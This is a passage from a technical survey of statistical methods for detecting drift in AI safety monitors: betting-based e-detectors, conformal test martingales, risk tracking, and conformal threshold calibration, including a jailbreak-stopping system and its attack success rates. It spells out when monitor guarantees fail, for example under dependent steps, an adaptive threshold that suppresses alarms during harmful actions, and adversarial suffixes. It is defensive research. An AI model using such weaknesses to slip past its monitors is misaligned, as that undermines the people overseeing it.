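Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* with a simulated series of zeros and ones. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound for its mean, with a 10% error allowance. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but not when they recomputed it as data arrived. Dividing the allowance among the checks restores validity, but when each check received half the allowance of the one before, the bound stopped tightening as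 data accumulated. Reducing the allowance more slowly let the bound keep tightening, but a bound built from bets was tighter at every sample size they tried.

### Evidence as winnings

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each score before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If $b_t(x)$ is the factor by which a score of $x$ multiplies the gambler's wealth, then

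$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,b_t(x_t), \qquad W_0 = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[b_t(x_t)\mid \text{past}\right]\le 1 \ \text{ if nothing has changed.}$$

The gambler can use all earlier scores to choose the bet. No strategy makes money on average while the null hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says how strong that evidence is:

$$P\left(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha .$$

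To see why, suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Their expected final wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A detector that alarms when wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 20,000.

Wealth processes of this kind are examples of e-processes, which are nonnegative running measures of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that the general definition is useful because some null hypotheses allow no profitable step-by-step bet but do have e-processes that grow when the hypothesis is false.

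The CUSUM already uses a bet of this sort. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$, which is a fair bet because it averages exactly 1 when scores come from $f_0$. Someone who doesn't know $f_0$ can't compute this ratio and needs a different bet.

### Betting on ranks

A conformal p-value replaces the unknown distribution with a rank. For the $n$th score, counting the reference scores and the new one,

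$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : x_i > x_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i \le n : x_i = x_n\}}{n},$$

where $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If a new score is the highest of 100, its p-value lies between 0 and 0.01.

In the standard version, each new score joins the reference sample after the detector has ranked it. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. They are independent because knowing a new score's rank, such as third highest of 100, gives no information about the order of the earlier scores.

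Any nonnegative function that averages 1 over uniform p-values is a fair bet, and multiplying such bets together gives a conformal test martingale. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present one.) One choice is the power bet, here with an exponent parameter of 0.3:

$$b(p) = 0.3\,p^{-0.7}, \qquad \log b(p) = \log 0.3 - 0.7\log p .$$

This bet makes money when $p$ is below about 0.18. At $p=0.5$, the gambler loses half the stake. At $p=0.01$, log wealth rises by about 2.0, so wealth grows 7.5-fold. Two such steps bring wealth to 57, and a third step brings it to 428, past the alarm threshold of 100.

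When nothing has changed, $-\log p$ averages 1, so log wealth falls by about 0.5 per step. Typical wealth therefore shrinks, but the bet is still fair because rare, very large winnings keep the average wealth at 1.

Real shifts rarely produce three p-values of 0.01 in a row. If normally distributed scores rise by one standard deviation and the reference sample is large and clean, log wealth grows by about 0.36 per step. The wealth from a bet that starts when the scores shift therefore passes 100 in roughly 13 steps. To detect falls in the scores as well, the gambler can put half the money on the same bet with $1-p$ in place of $p$.

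### A late change, and restarted bets

The 13-step delay applies only if the gambler has one unit of wealth when the change happens. After 1,000 quiet steps, log wealth is about −504, and recovering that at 0.36 per step takes about 1,400 more steps, so the test would miss a shift halfway through a 2,000-step episode. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the detection delay of a conformal test martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period.

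The remedy is to start a fresh bet at every step. Shin and colleagues call the result an e-detector. Adding up all the bets, or keeping the largest, gives

$$D_t^{\text{sum}} = b_t\left(D_{t-1}^{\text{sum}}+1\right), \qquad D_t^{\text{max}} = b_t\max\left(D_{t-1}^{\text{max}},1\right),$$

with both starting at zero. These are the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and the CUSUM, with bets in place of likelihood ratios.

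Because one new unit enters at each step, the expected total when the detector stops is at most the expected number of steps. A detector that stops when the total reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$. This guarantee is much weaker than the one from Ville's inequality. With $\alpha=0.01$, it allows a false alarm every 100 steps on average, so nearly every 2,000-step episode could contain one.

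*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a second bound for e-detectors alongside the first. If the alarm threshold is $A$, the chance of a false alarm within $m$ steps is at most $m/A$. A 1% risk over 2,000 steps therefore needs a threshold of 200,000. The table gives approximate delays for a rise of one standard deviation at step 1,000, using the power bet and a large, clean reference sample.

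| Detector | Guarantee | False-alarm risk in 2,000 steps | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, alarm at 100 | any-alarm risk at most 1% | at most 1% | about 1,400 steps |
| Restarted bets, alarm at 100 | average run length at least 100 | no useful limit | about 13 steps |
| Restarted bets, alarm at 200,000 | average run length at least 200,000 | at most 1% | about 34 steps |

The CUSUM in the earlier worked example detected the same shift in 21 steps with the same false-alarm risk, but it relied on knowing that the scores were normally distributed. The betting test took 13 steps longer because it did not assume this.

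If nobody knows how long the episode will last, the gambler can split one unit of money among bets that start at every possible step. Saha and Ramdas suggest giving the bet that starts at step $k$ a share proportional to $1/(k\,(1+\log k)^2)$. The probability of ever raising a false alarm then stays below $\alpha$, but later bets start with less money, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time of change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) that no detector with this guarantee can avoid such growth, even if it knows the distributions before and after the change.

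Logarithmic growth adds much less delay than relying on a single bet. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found that restarting made detection about 350 times faster for the changes that occurred latest.

### When drifted scores enter the reference

A second weakness of the standard conformal test is that its reference sample keeps growing after a change. Suppose an episode supplies its own reference, the first ten scores are normal, and every later score is higher than all ten. The first of the later scores has a p-value below 0.1. The tenth is ranked with nine others like it, so its p-value can be as high as 0.5. On average, a power bet that starts at the change peaks after nine steps at a log wealth of about 3.5, or a wealth of 32. Its wealth then falls, so it often never reaches 100 even though the scores have changed completely.

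Researchers call this contamination. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) shows it in a simulation with a change at step 300. The average p-value jumps away from 0.5, then gradually returns as the shifted scores come to look ordinary. Having more normal scores from before the change delays the problem, so it is worst when drift starts early.

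Keeping the reference fixed prevents contamination but makes the simple bets unfair. If the stored scores happen to be slightly low, new scores will look slightly high. With 100 stored scores, the average p-value of normal scores is typically off by about 0.03. A gambler who learns the direction of this error can gain about 0.005 in log wealth per step, so their wealth can pass 100 after about 900 steps without any drift.

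Shaer and colleagues charge the gambler for this uncertainty. With $n$ reference scores, the share of them below any given value is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true probability, for all values at once, except with probability $\delta$. Writing $\hat p_t$ for the share of reference scores at or below the new one, their bet is essentially

$$b_t = 1+\kappa\left[\eta_t\left(\hat p_t-\tfrac12\right)-|\eta_t|\,\epsilon\right], \qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{\tfrac12+\epsilon}.$$

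The stake $\eta_t$ is positive for a bet on higher scores and negative for a bet on lower ones. An algorithm adjusts it based on past results. Liu and colleagues compare the last term to a tax that the gambler pays whatever the outcome. The bet is profitable only if the average rank has moved by more than $\epsilon$.

With $\delta=0.1$ and 100 reference scores, $\epsilon$ is 0.12, so the test cannot detect shifts of less than about 0.44 standard deviations in normally distributed scores. With 500 scores, the limit falls to about 0.19. This agrees with results from Shaer and colleagues, who used an image classifier's uncertainty to detect corrupted photographs. Their conditional test, whose guarantee applies to the particular reference sample in use, beat the standard test when that sample contained at least 500 images.

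The false-alarm guarantee is also looser than $\alpha$ because the error band can be wrong. If the band is right, the risk of any false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues give the overall limit as $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\delta$, which is 14.5% for the settings in Shaer and colleagues' synthetic experiments ($\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$).

Conditional tests also lose betting wealth in quiet periods. Liu and colleagues found that the original version's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations. Their version, which restarts the bets, detected shifts two to five times faster after quiet periods of 4,000 to 8,000 observations.

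Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out the fair odds exactly. The $n$ reference scores leave $n+1$ slots into which a new score can fall. If $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ new scores fell into slot $j$, then under the null hypothesis the next one does so with probability

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

Suppose the reference has 99 scores and the first five new scores all exceed the highest of them. The correct chance that the sixth will too is 6/105, or 5.7%. Ignoring the first five new scores would give 1%, which is too low because the run suggests that the reference sample may have missed the upper tail. Bets at the correct odds keep the chance of any false alarm below $\alpha$ with no second error term. But the odds adapt to the new scores, so the signal from a lasting shift fades. Kuang and Xia prove that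 a reference sample of fixed size limits the power of every distribution-free detector.

They also show that betting on the average rank misses symmetric changes. If the standard deviation of normal scores doubles, the average rank stays at one half, so the bet gains nothing. For the monitor with a threshold of 1.645, that change would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 21%. A second bet, on whether scores fall in the tails or near the centre, detects this change.

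All the fixed-reference tests assume that the episode's scores come from the same distribution as the stored scores, so a test with enough statistical power will raise an alarm on any harmless episode that differs from the reference sample.

### Testing for damage instead of change

*Retrain or not retrain* proposes using conformal test martingales to signal when a prediction algorithm needs retraining. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the data may change without hurting a model's performance, in which case the alarm only causes cost and delay. They therefore test the model's error rate instead.

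Let $\ell_t$ be 1 if the monitor is wrong on step $t$ and 0 if it is right. (The method works for any bounded loss.) Let $R_S$ be the average loss on calibration data, $R_T$ the average loss in deployment, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: R_T \le R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}, \qquad H_1: R_T > R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

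Neither risk is known, so the test uses a cautious estimate of each. From labelled calibration data it computes an upper bound $\hat U_S$ on $R_S$, which fails with probability at most $\delta_S$. As labelled deployment data arrive, it updates a lower bound $\hat L_t$ on $R_T$. The chance that this bound is ever too high, at any step, is at most $\delta_T$. The detector alarms when

$$\hat L_t > \hat U_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

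and its any-alarm risk is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$.

The lower bound can come from bets. For each candidate error rate $m$, a gambler bets that the true rate is higher, with wealth

$$W_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left[1+\lambda_i(\ell_i-m)\right],$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a stake chosen before step $i$. The test rejects $m$ once this wealth reaches $1/\delta_T$, and $\hat L_t$ is the smallest rate not yet rejected.

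Suppose the monitor's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 26%. If calibration data put an upper bound of 7.5% on the original rate and the tolerance is five percentage points, $\hat L_t$ must exceed 12.5%. With $\delta_T=0.025$ and well-chosen stakes, this takes about 56 labelled safe steps. A rise to 8% would be within the tolerance, so the any-alarm guarantee would still apply.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits. Of the corruptions they applied, only shifting the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although this looks mild to a person. In a second experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently reduced the share of sets containing the right label by more than the tolerated five percentage points.

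The guarantee still holds if the error rate changes over time, but the test then concerns the average error rate since monitoring began. If the false-positive rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 26%, the running average takes about 560 more steps to pass 12.5%. Starting a new test at every step removes this lag, but it guarantees only an average run length, as e-detectors do.

Among these methods, risk tracking comes closest to testing whether a safety monitor has stopped working, but it requires knowing which steps were really harmful. Someone could label safe steps to track false alarms, at some expense. Tracking missed harms requires harmful steps, which most episodes don't contain.

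Labels would also help distinguish a rise in harmful actions from a change in how the monitor scores actions, since either can raise the flag rate. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) describes a label-conditional martingale, which ranks each observation only against others with the same label. This martingale can grow if safe actions start to score higher, but it isn't expected to grow if harmful actions become more common and score as they always did. A separate martingale on the labels themselves can detect a change in how common harm is.

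Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, handle benign shifts by adjusting the reference sample. One martingale watches only a model's inputs. When it signals a change, a classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones and thereby estimates how much more common each kind of input has become. A second martingale compares the model's errors with reference errors weighted by those estimates:

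$$p_{n}^{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[\mathbf{1}\{v_i>v_{n}\}+u_{n}\mathbf{1}\{v_i=v_{n}\}\right], \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

Here $v_i$ measures how far a prediction was from the true answer. If a coding agent switched to a kind of work that was rare in the reference sample, the few matching examples would get more weight. An alarm from both martingales points to inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting to handle. An alarm from the second alone suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed.

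On medical-expenditure data with a harmless change in the patient population, an unweighted martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the weighted one didn't. Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly WATCH and risk tracking detected changes in the relation between inputs and answers. On three datasets, WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 observations on average, and risk tracking needed 537, 603 and 803. However, they set the tolerance to zero, so the comparison doesn't test risk tracking's ability to ignore small losses. WATCH also needs the true answers to compute its errors.

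### Substitutes for labels

Two recent methods need no labels during deployment, but each makes another assumption instead. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses a classifier trained beforehand on labeled examples from normal operation and from each known kind of failure. During deployment, the gambler bets that the classifier's next output will be the failure it has output most often so far, rather than "normal". The test keeps its false-alarm guarantee and eventually detects a failure if the classifier is separable, meaning that its most frequent output for each kind of data is the correct one.

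For an activation monitor, the training examples could be activations from episodes where the probe was known to work and episodes where it was known to fail. The test would then target harmful drift specifically and could also identify the type of failure. It is not guaranteed to detect types of failure missing from the training data. Hsu and Shekhar show that the test tolerates some mismatch between training and deployment, but less when the classifier separates the cases less clearly.

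Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, assume less about what might go wrong. Their gambler keeps revising a function $\hat f_t$ that should be large for changed data, and the return on each bet is

$$r_t = \hat f_t(x_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat f_t(z_i),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are stored normal examples. The function can come from a classifier trained on numerical representations of text, or from a language model that proposes concepts to check. In tests on three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, adaptive detectors found shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

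The guarantee covers average run length and holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough in the experiments. It also requires the gambler to choose $\hat f_t$ without looking at the calibration examples. The method detects any change it can learn to describe, so an alarm does not indicate whether the monitor's error rates have worsened.

### Which guarantees survive dependent steps

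Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. The steps don't have to be independent, but dependence between them can make a bet that looks fair very unfair.

Suppose an agent's scores stay almost constant for ten steps at a time, even though nothing is wrong. Each p-value is still uniform on its own, but the gambler collects the same winnings ten times. A single power bet passes 100 within the first ten steps whenever $p$ is below 0.093, so the false-alarm risk is about 9% rather than 1%. With restarted bets and a threshold of 200,000, each ten-step block has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, which makes at least one almost certain over 2,000 steps.

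Conformal test martingales assume exchangeable steps, the fixed-reference tests assume independent scores from one distribution, and risk tracking assumes independent losses, so their guarantees fail here. The label-free methods of Zhou and colleagues and of Hsu and Shekhar also assume independence.

WATCH originally stated its main theorem without restricting how observations depend on one another. Prinster and colleagues then found a counterexample with only three observations, and the corrected theorem requires "bag sufficiency", which means that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Their experiments satisfy this condition, but an agent run generally won't, because the next action depends on the latest one.

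A developer can sometimes build the dependence into the null hypothesis. Saha and Ramdas construct detectors for a two-state Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. A monitor's flags could form such a chain, with "flagged" and "not flagged" as the states. The detector would look for a change in the probabilities of moving between them, and its guarantee would hold as long as the chance of a flag at each step depended only on whether the previous step was flagged.

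Shin and colleagues' e-detectors require only an upper limit on each score's expected value given the past. If a score $x_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and this expected value never exceeds $\mu_0$, then $1+\lambda(x_t-\mu_0)$ is a valid bet for any $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/\mu_0$, however the scores depend on one another. This condition is demanding for ordinary scores, because a monitor may flag 1% of safe actions overall but 30% of those that follow a flagged action. Keeping the bet valid would then require setting $\mu_0$ to 30% rather than 1%, which would make the bet nearly useless.

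The condition is easier to meet for test questions inserted into a temporary copy of the context. At each check, software can draw a harmful request at random from a fixed bank. The chance of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, is then the monitor's current miss rate on that bank. Suppose the null hypothesis is that this rate is at most 20%, and the gambler bets that it has risen to 50%. Wealth is multiplied by 2.5 after each miss and by 0.625 after each detection. At a miss rate of 20%, these factors average exactly 1 whatever the episode contains, even if its steps depend strongly on one another.

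If the miss rate rises to 50%, a bet that starts at the change reaches 100 after about 21 questions. An alarm from this test means the monitor now misses more of the requests in the bank. This is direct evidence of harmful drift if those requests resemble the harm that might occur.

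## Conformal thresholds and what survives when the data shift

Betting tests can show that scores have changed, but a developer also has to choose an initial threshold and decide what to do with it after a drift alarm. Conformal methods can help with both decisions. They set thresholds using the ranking argument behind conformal p-values, and several extensions try to keep the promised error rate when new data differ from the calibration data. Detecting drift is a separate task, and the conformal tool for it is the test martingale.

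### One threshold for a whole episode

Calibrating on complete episodes, as described earlier for drift detectors, works equally well for the monitor's own threshold. Here $M_i$ is the monitor's highest score in the $i$th of $n$ safe episodes. Dependence between steps again does not invalidate the calibration.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal calibration from yes-or-no errors to other losses. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss from false alarms in episode $i$ when the threshold is $\lambda$. The loss must never increase as the threshold rises, and it must have a known maximum $B$. The method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

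$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

If the next episode is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration episodes, its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. If the developer could choose the threshold from all $n+1$ episodes, including the new one, exchangeability would make the new episode's expected loss equal the average over all of them, which is at most $\alpha$. Because the developer doesn't know the new episode's loss, they use the worst possible value, $B$, which can only raise the threshold and so can only reduce the loss.

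To limit any-alarm risk, let the loss be 1 if $M_i>\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. With 499 safe episodes and a 1% target, at most four episodes may exceed the threshold $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the fifth-highest $M_i$. With fewer than 99 episodes, no finite threshold meets the target.

A developer who pays reviewers for each alarm might prefer to limit the average number of false alarms per episode, counting at most 20 in any one episode. To keep that average at or below 0.1, the developer can allow at most 80 false alarms in total across 999 calibration episodes, because $(80+20)/1000=0.1$. With only 199 calibration episodes, the developer can allow none.

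A loss that adds false alarms to missed harms doesn't qualify because it isn't monotone. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed harms. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which the method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to $B$.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new case. A particular calibration set can therefore produce a threshold whose true risk is above the target. With 99 independent episodes and a 1% target, the threshold has about a 14% chance of a true any-alarm risk above 2%. With 499 episodes, the chance is about 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues observed this kind of variation when they limited the share of polyp pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random data splits, the miss rate averaged 9.87% against a target of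 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The limit also holds only on average across kinds of episode. A developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of work, but at a 1% target each threshold needs at least 99 safe episodes of that kind. Thresholds can also be split by episode length, with one for the first 1,000 steps and another, calibrated only on episodes that lasted longer, for the next 1,000. The chance of a false alarm in either stretch is then at most the sum of the two limits.

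### Conf-Guard: a limit on missed attacks

A threshold calibrated on safe episodes limits false alarms, even if the monitor is bad at detecting harm. Conf-Guard, a system by Zhang and colleagues that stops jailbreak conversations, limits misses instead. It is calibrated on $n$ malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the model first gave a harmful reply.

Write the score so that a high value is suspicious, and let $G_i$ be the highest score in attack $i$ up to and including that turn. If the attack never succeeds, set $G_i=\infty$, because there was nothing to stop. Conf-Guard ends a conversation, and withholds the latest reply, as soon as the score reaches

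$$\hat\lambda=\sup\left\{\lambda:\ \#\{i\le n: G_i\ge\lambda\}\ \ge\ (n+1)\gamma\right\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of attacks that the developer wants to stop in time. With 60 attacks and $\gamma=0.9$, at least 55 of them must reach the threshold. The theorem is

$$P\left(G_{n+1}\ge\hat\lambda\right)\ge\gamma .$$

The conformal guarantee requires the $n+1$ conversation-label pairs to be exchangeable, and the developer must choose the score function independently of them. In practice, the new attack must come from the same mixture of attackers as the calibration attacks and target the same model. Tuning the score function on the calibration attacks would also invalidate the guarantee.

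If scores usually change as conversations grow longer, they also change in the calibration attacks, so the threshold already allows for it. This kind of drift doesn't have to be detected, although it may make the monitor less useful.

Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard on attacks generated by a language model using 13 strategies and on attacks written by people. They found no violations of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, underlying classifier and type of check (on the user's prompt or the model's reply). The guarantee held with as few as 15 calibration attacks, and the results with 60 were close to those with 416.

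The guarantee does not limit how many benign conversations the system stops. In one comparison, the researchers set each system to stop 5% of benign conversations and measured how often attacks succeeded against models prompted to be unusually compliant.

| Source of attacks | Attacks that succeeded, best existing classifier | Attacks that succeeded, Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
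| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| People | 56.2% | 47.2% |

The version built on the WildGuard classifier let 19.1% of the human-written attacks succeed even when it stopped 15% of benign conversations. Promising to stop 90% of such attacks would therefore be possible but very disruptive for ordinary users.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on ten strategies and testing on the other three. The promised rate usually held. One exception was a version built on Llama Prompt Guard 2.

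Conf-Guard scores text, but the theorem applies to any score, including the running output of an activation probe.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Suppose deployment contains the same kinds of episode as the calibration set in different proportions. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for this by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set out its formula and assumptions. Applied to any-alarm risk, it picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

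$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\mathbf{1}\{M_i>\lambda\}+r_{\text{new}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i+r_{\text{new}}}\le\alpha ,$$

where the density ratio $r_i$ is how many times more common episodes like $i$ are in deployment than in the calibration data.

For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration episodes are coding and 100 are creative writing, but deployment is split evenly between the two. Each coding episode gets a ratio of 0.56 and each writing episode gets 5. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum r_i)^2/\sum r_i^2$, gives 360, so the correction reduces the effective sample size by almost two thirds.

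If only ten calibration episodes were writing episodes, the ratio for writing would be 50. For a new writing episode, the $r_{\text{new}}$ term alone would contribute 4.8%, which is above a 1% target. No finite threshold would qualify, so the monitor would keep its false-alarm guarantee but never alarm on writing, making it useless for those episodes. Lin and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for question answering, where the method returns every possible answer.

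The method assumes that scores for each kind of input have the same distribution as at calibration. It can correct for a change in the mix of inputs, but not for a probe whose direction has reversed.

The ratios also have to be known or accurately estimated. A classifier like the one in WATCH can estimate them, but it needs a batch of new inputs, and a live episode is only one input. The episode's steps could serve as the batch, but they share file names, a topic and a user, so a classifier could identify them by details unrelated to the monitor's errors.

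Leong found a severe version of this problem in text classifiers. Each classifier returned a set of labels that could contain "safe", "harmful", both or neither. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set, and the target was 90%. After a drift alarm, Leong used a logistic regression to distinguish the classifier's internal representations of 300 calibration prompts from those of new prompts, and estimated the density ratios from its output. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

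For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no probability of coming from the new distribution, so every weight fell to 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction had no effect. The effective sample size didn't reveal the problem, since it was 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

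Leong then compressed the representations to their 32 main dimensions before estimating the ratios. On a stream that switched to public jailbreak prompts, this raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Llama Guard's effective sample size at 32 dimensions was only about 20. Leong didn't test whether compression restored coverage under other kinds of shift.

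The fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, didn't need compression. Reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, but by only two percentage points on prompts with suffixes optimised to fool it.

These results are weak evidence that reweighting can repair a monitor. All the calibration prompts were safe and all the later ones were harmful, so more changed than the mix of inputs, which is all the method is designed to handle. Reweighting safe prompts doesn't show how a classifier scores harmful ones. Leong also fixed the new prompt's weight at 1 instead of using the exact formula, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to these figures.

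Lin and colleagues reduce the problem of extreme ratios by replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. In their tests on multiple-choice questions from unfamiliar subjects, this gave more reliable coverage than the unweighted method. Their method still needs a batch of prompts from the new subject.

### A limit on how much coverage is lost

Barber and colleagues took another approach in 2023 by asking how much coverage conformal prediction loses when the data aren't exchangeable. The developer fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration point in advance. The loss of coverage is then at most

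$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\,d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution changes if calibration point $i$ and the new point trade places. This measure, the total variation distance, is the largest change in the probability of any event. It is zero for exchangeable data and can't exceed 1.

The bound holds for any shift, but the developer has to know the $d_i$ or an upper limit on them. Lin and colleagues note that nobody can estimate these distances in practice without the true labels of the new data, and that choosing the weights still relies on heuristics.

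The bound can also be loose when the shift is known exactly. The earlier monitor has standard normal safe scores and a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Suppose the scores are independent and rise by one standard deviation. With equal weights and many calibration scores, each $d_i$ is 0.52, so the bound allows a false-alarm rate of up to 57%, while the actual rate is 26%.

For slow drift, a developer could give more weight to recent steps of the same episode. If each step back multiplies the weight by 0.99, the weighted average age of the scores is 100 steps. With drift of 0.001 standard deviations per step, the bound then allows about 11% false alarms instead of 5%. But those recent steps are unlabelled, so if the agent has been doing something harmful, its high scores will push up the threshold.

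That calculation also assumes independent steps. Because $d_i$ depends on the whole sequence, ordinary correlation between steps counts as a departure from exchangeability. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 and there is no drift, swapping two distant scores puts each among neighbours it doesn't resemble, and $d_i$ exceeds 0.6. With equal weights, the bound then allows a false-alarm rate above 60%, so it is nearly useless for the steps of a single episode.

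### Adjusting the threshold after each error

If the true label arrives after every step, the threshold can correct itself without any model of the shift. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the level used at step $t$ changes according to

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

To control false alarms, the monitor could flag a step if its score exceeds the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the reference sample. After it flags a safe step ($\text{err}_t=1$), $\alpha_t$ falls and the threshold rises. After a safe step it doesn't flag ($\text{err}_t=0$), the threshold falls slightly. The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast $\alpha_t$ adapts.

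Let $\bar e_T$ be the average error over the first $T$ steps. For any sequence of data, it satisfies

$$|\bar e_T-\alpha|\;\le\;\frac1T\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

This result is strong for long streams because it requires neither exchangeability nor independence. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, the right-hand side is $96/T$. The error rate must therefore be within 0.96 percentage points of the target after 10,000 steps, and within 4.8 points after 2,000. After 50 steps the bound is 1.92, which is vacuous because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

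The error is usually smaller than this bound if the starting level is nearly right. But Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is approximately tight in the worst case just after the start, which is when a short episode takes place.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold erratic. With $\gamma=0.1$, the bound at 200 steps falls from 48 percentage points to about 5. But a single false alarm would lower the level from 0.05 to −0.045. A negative level means an infinite threshold, so the monitor would be unable to raise an alarm for about nine steps.

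*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size and lists several successors that address this. The long-run bound makes no assumptions about the data, but much of the other theory in the 2021 paper does. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), that theory also needs two assumptions that amount to a fixed prediction model and a fixed reference distribution. These assumptions don't suit most forecasting, but a locked monitor with a stored reference sample would satisfy both.

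Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. Error rates over 500-day windows stayed close to the target even when a fixed threshold failed, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They could label each forecast right or wrong from the next day's prices, but labeling an agent run requires someone to judge whether each action was safe.

Treating every alarm as a false alarm would be dangerous, although it would avoid the labelling. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and an agent starts taking clearly harmful actions, each of which the monitor correctly flags. Each alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095. After six alarms the level is below zero, and the monitor raises no alarms for about the next 14 actions, whatever the agent does. The overall alarm rate would still look correct, because the rule keeps it on target by suppressing alarms.

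### Asking for a few labels

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents OCPQ, a method that needs fewer true labels. At each step, OCPQ either returns a set of possible labels or asks for the true one, never both. This matches a common arrangement in which a monitor that uses little compute handles most inputs with no further check and passes a few to a person or a stronger model.

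OCPQ chooses among a fixed list $M$ of candidate thresholds. At each step, it requests a label with probability $\varepsilon$ and uses it to score every candidate. A candidate scores zero if its prediction set would have missed the true label. Otherwise, it scores more for a stricter cut-off, which usually gives a smaller set. Dividing each score by $\varepsilon$ compensates for the steps without labels, so the running totals are correct on average. The method then picks thresholds at random, favouring those with higher totals.

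If $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, the expected coverage over $T$ steps is at least

$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{T^{1/3}},$$

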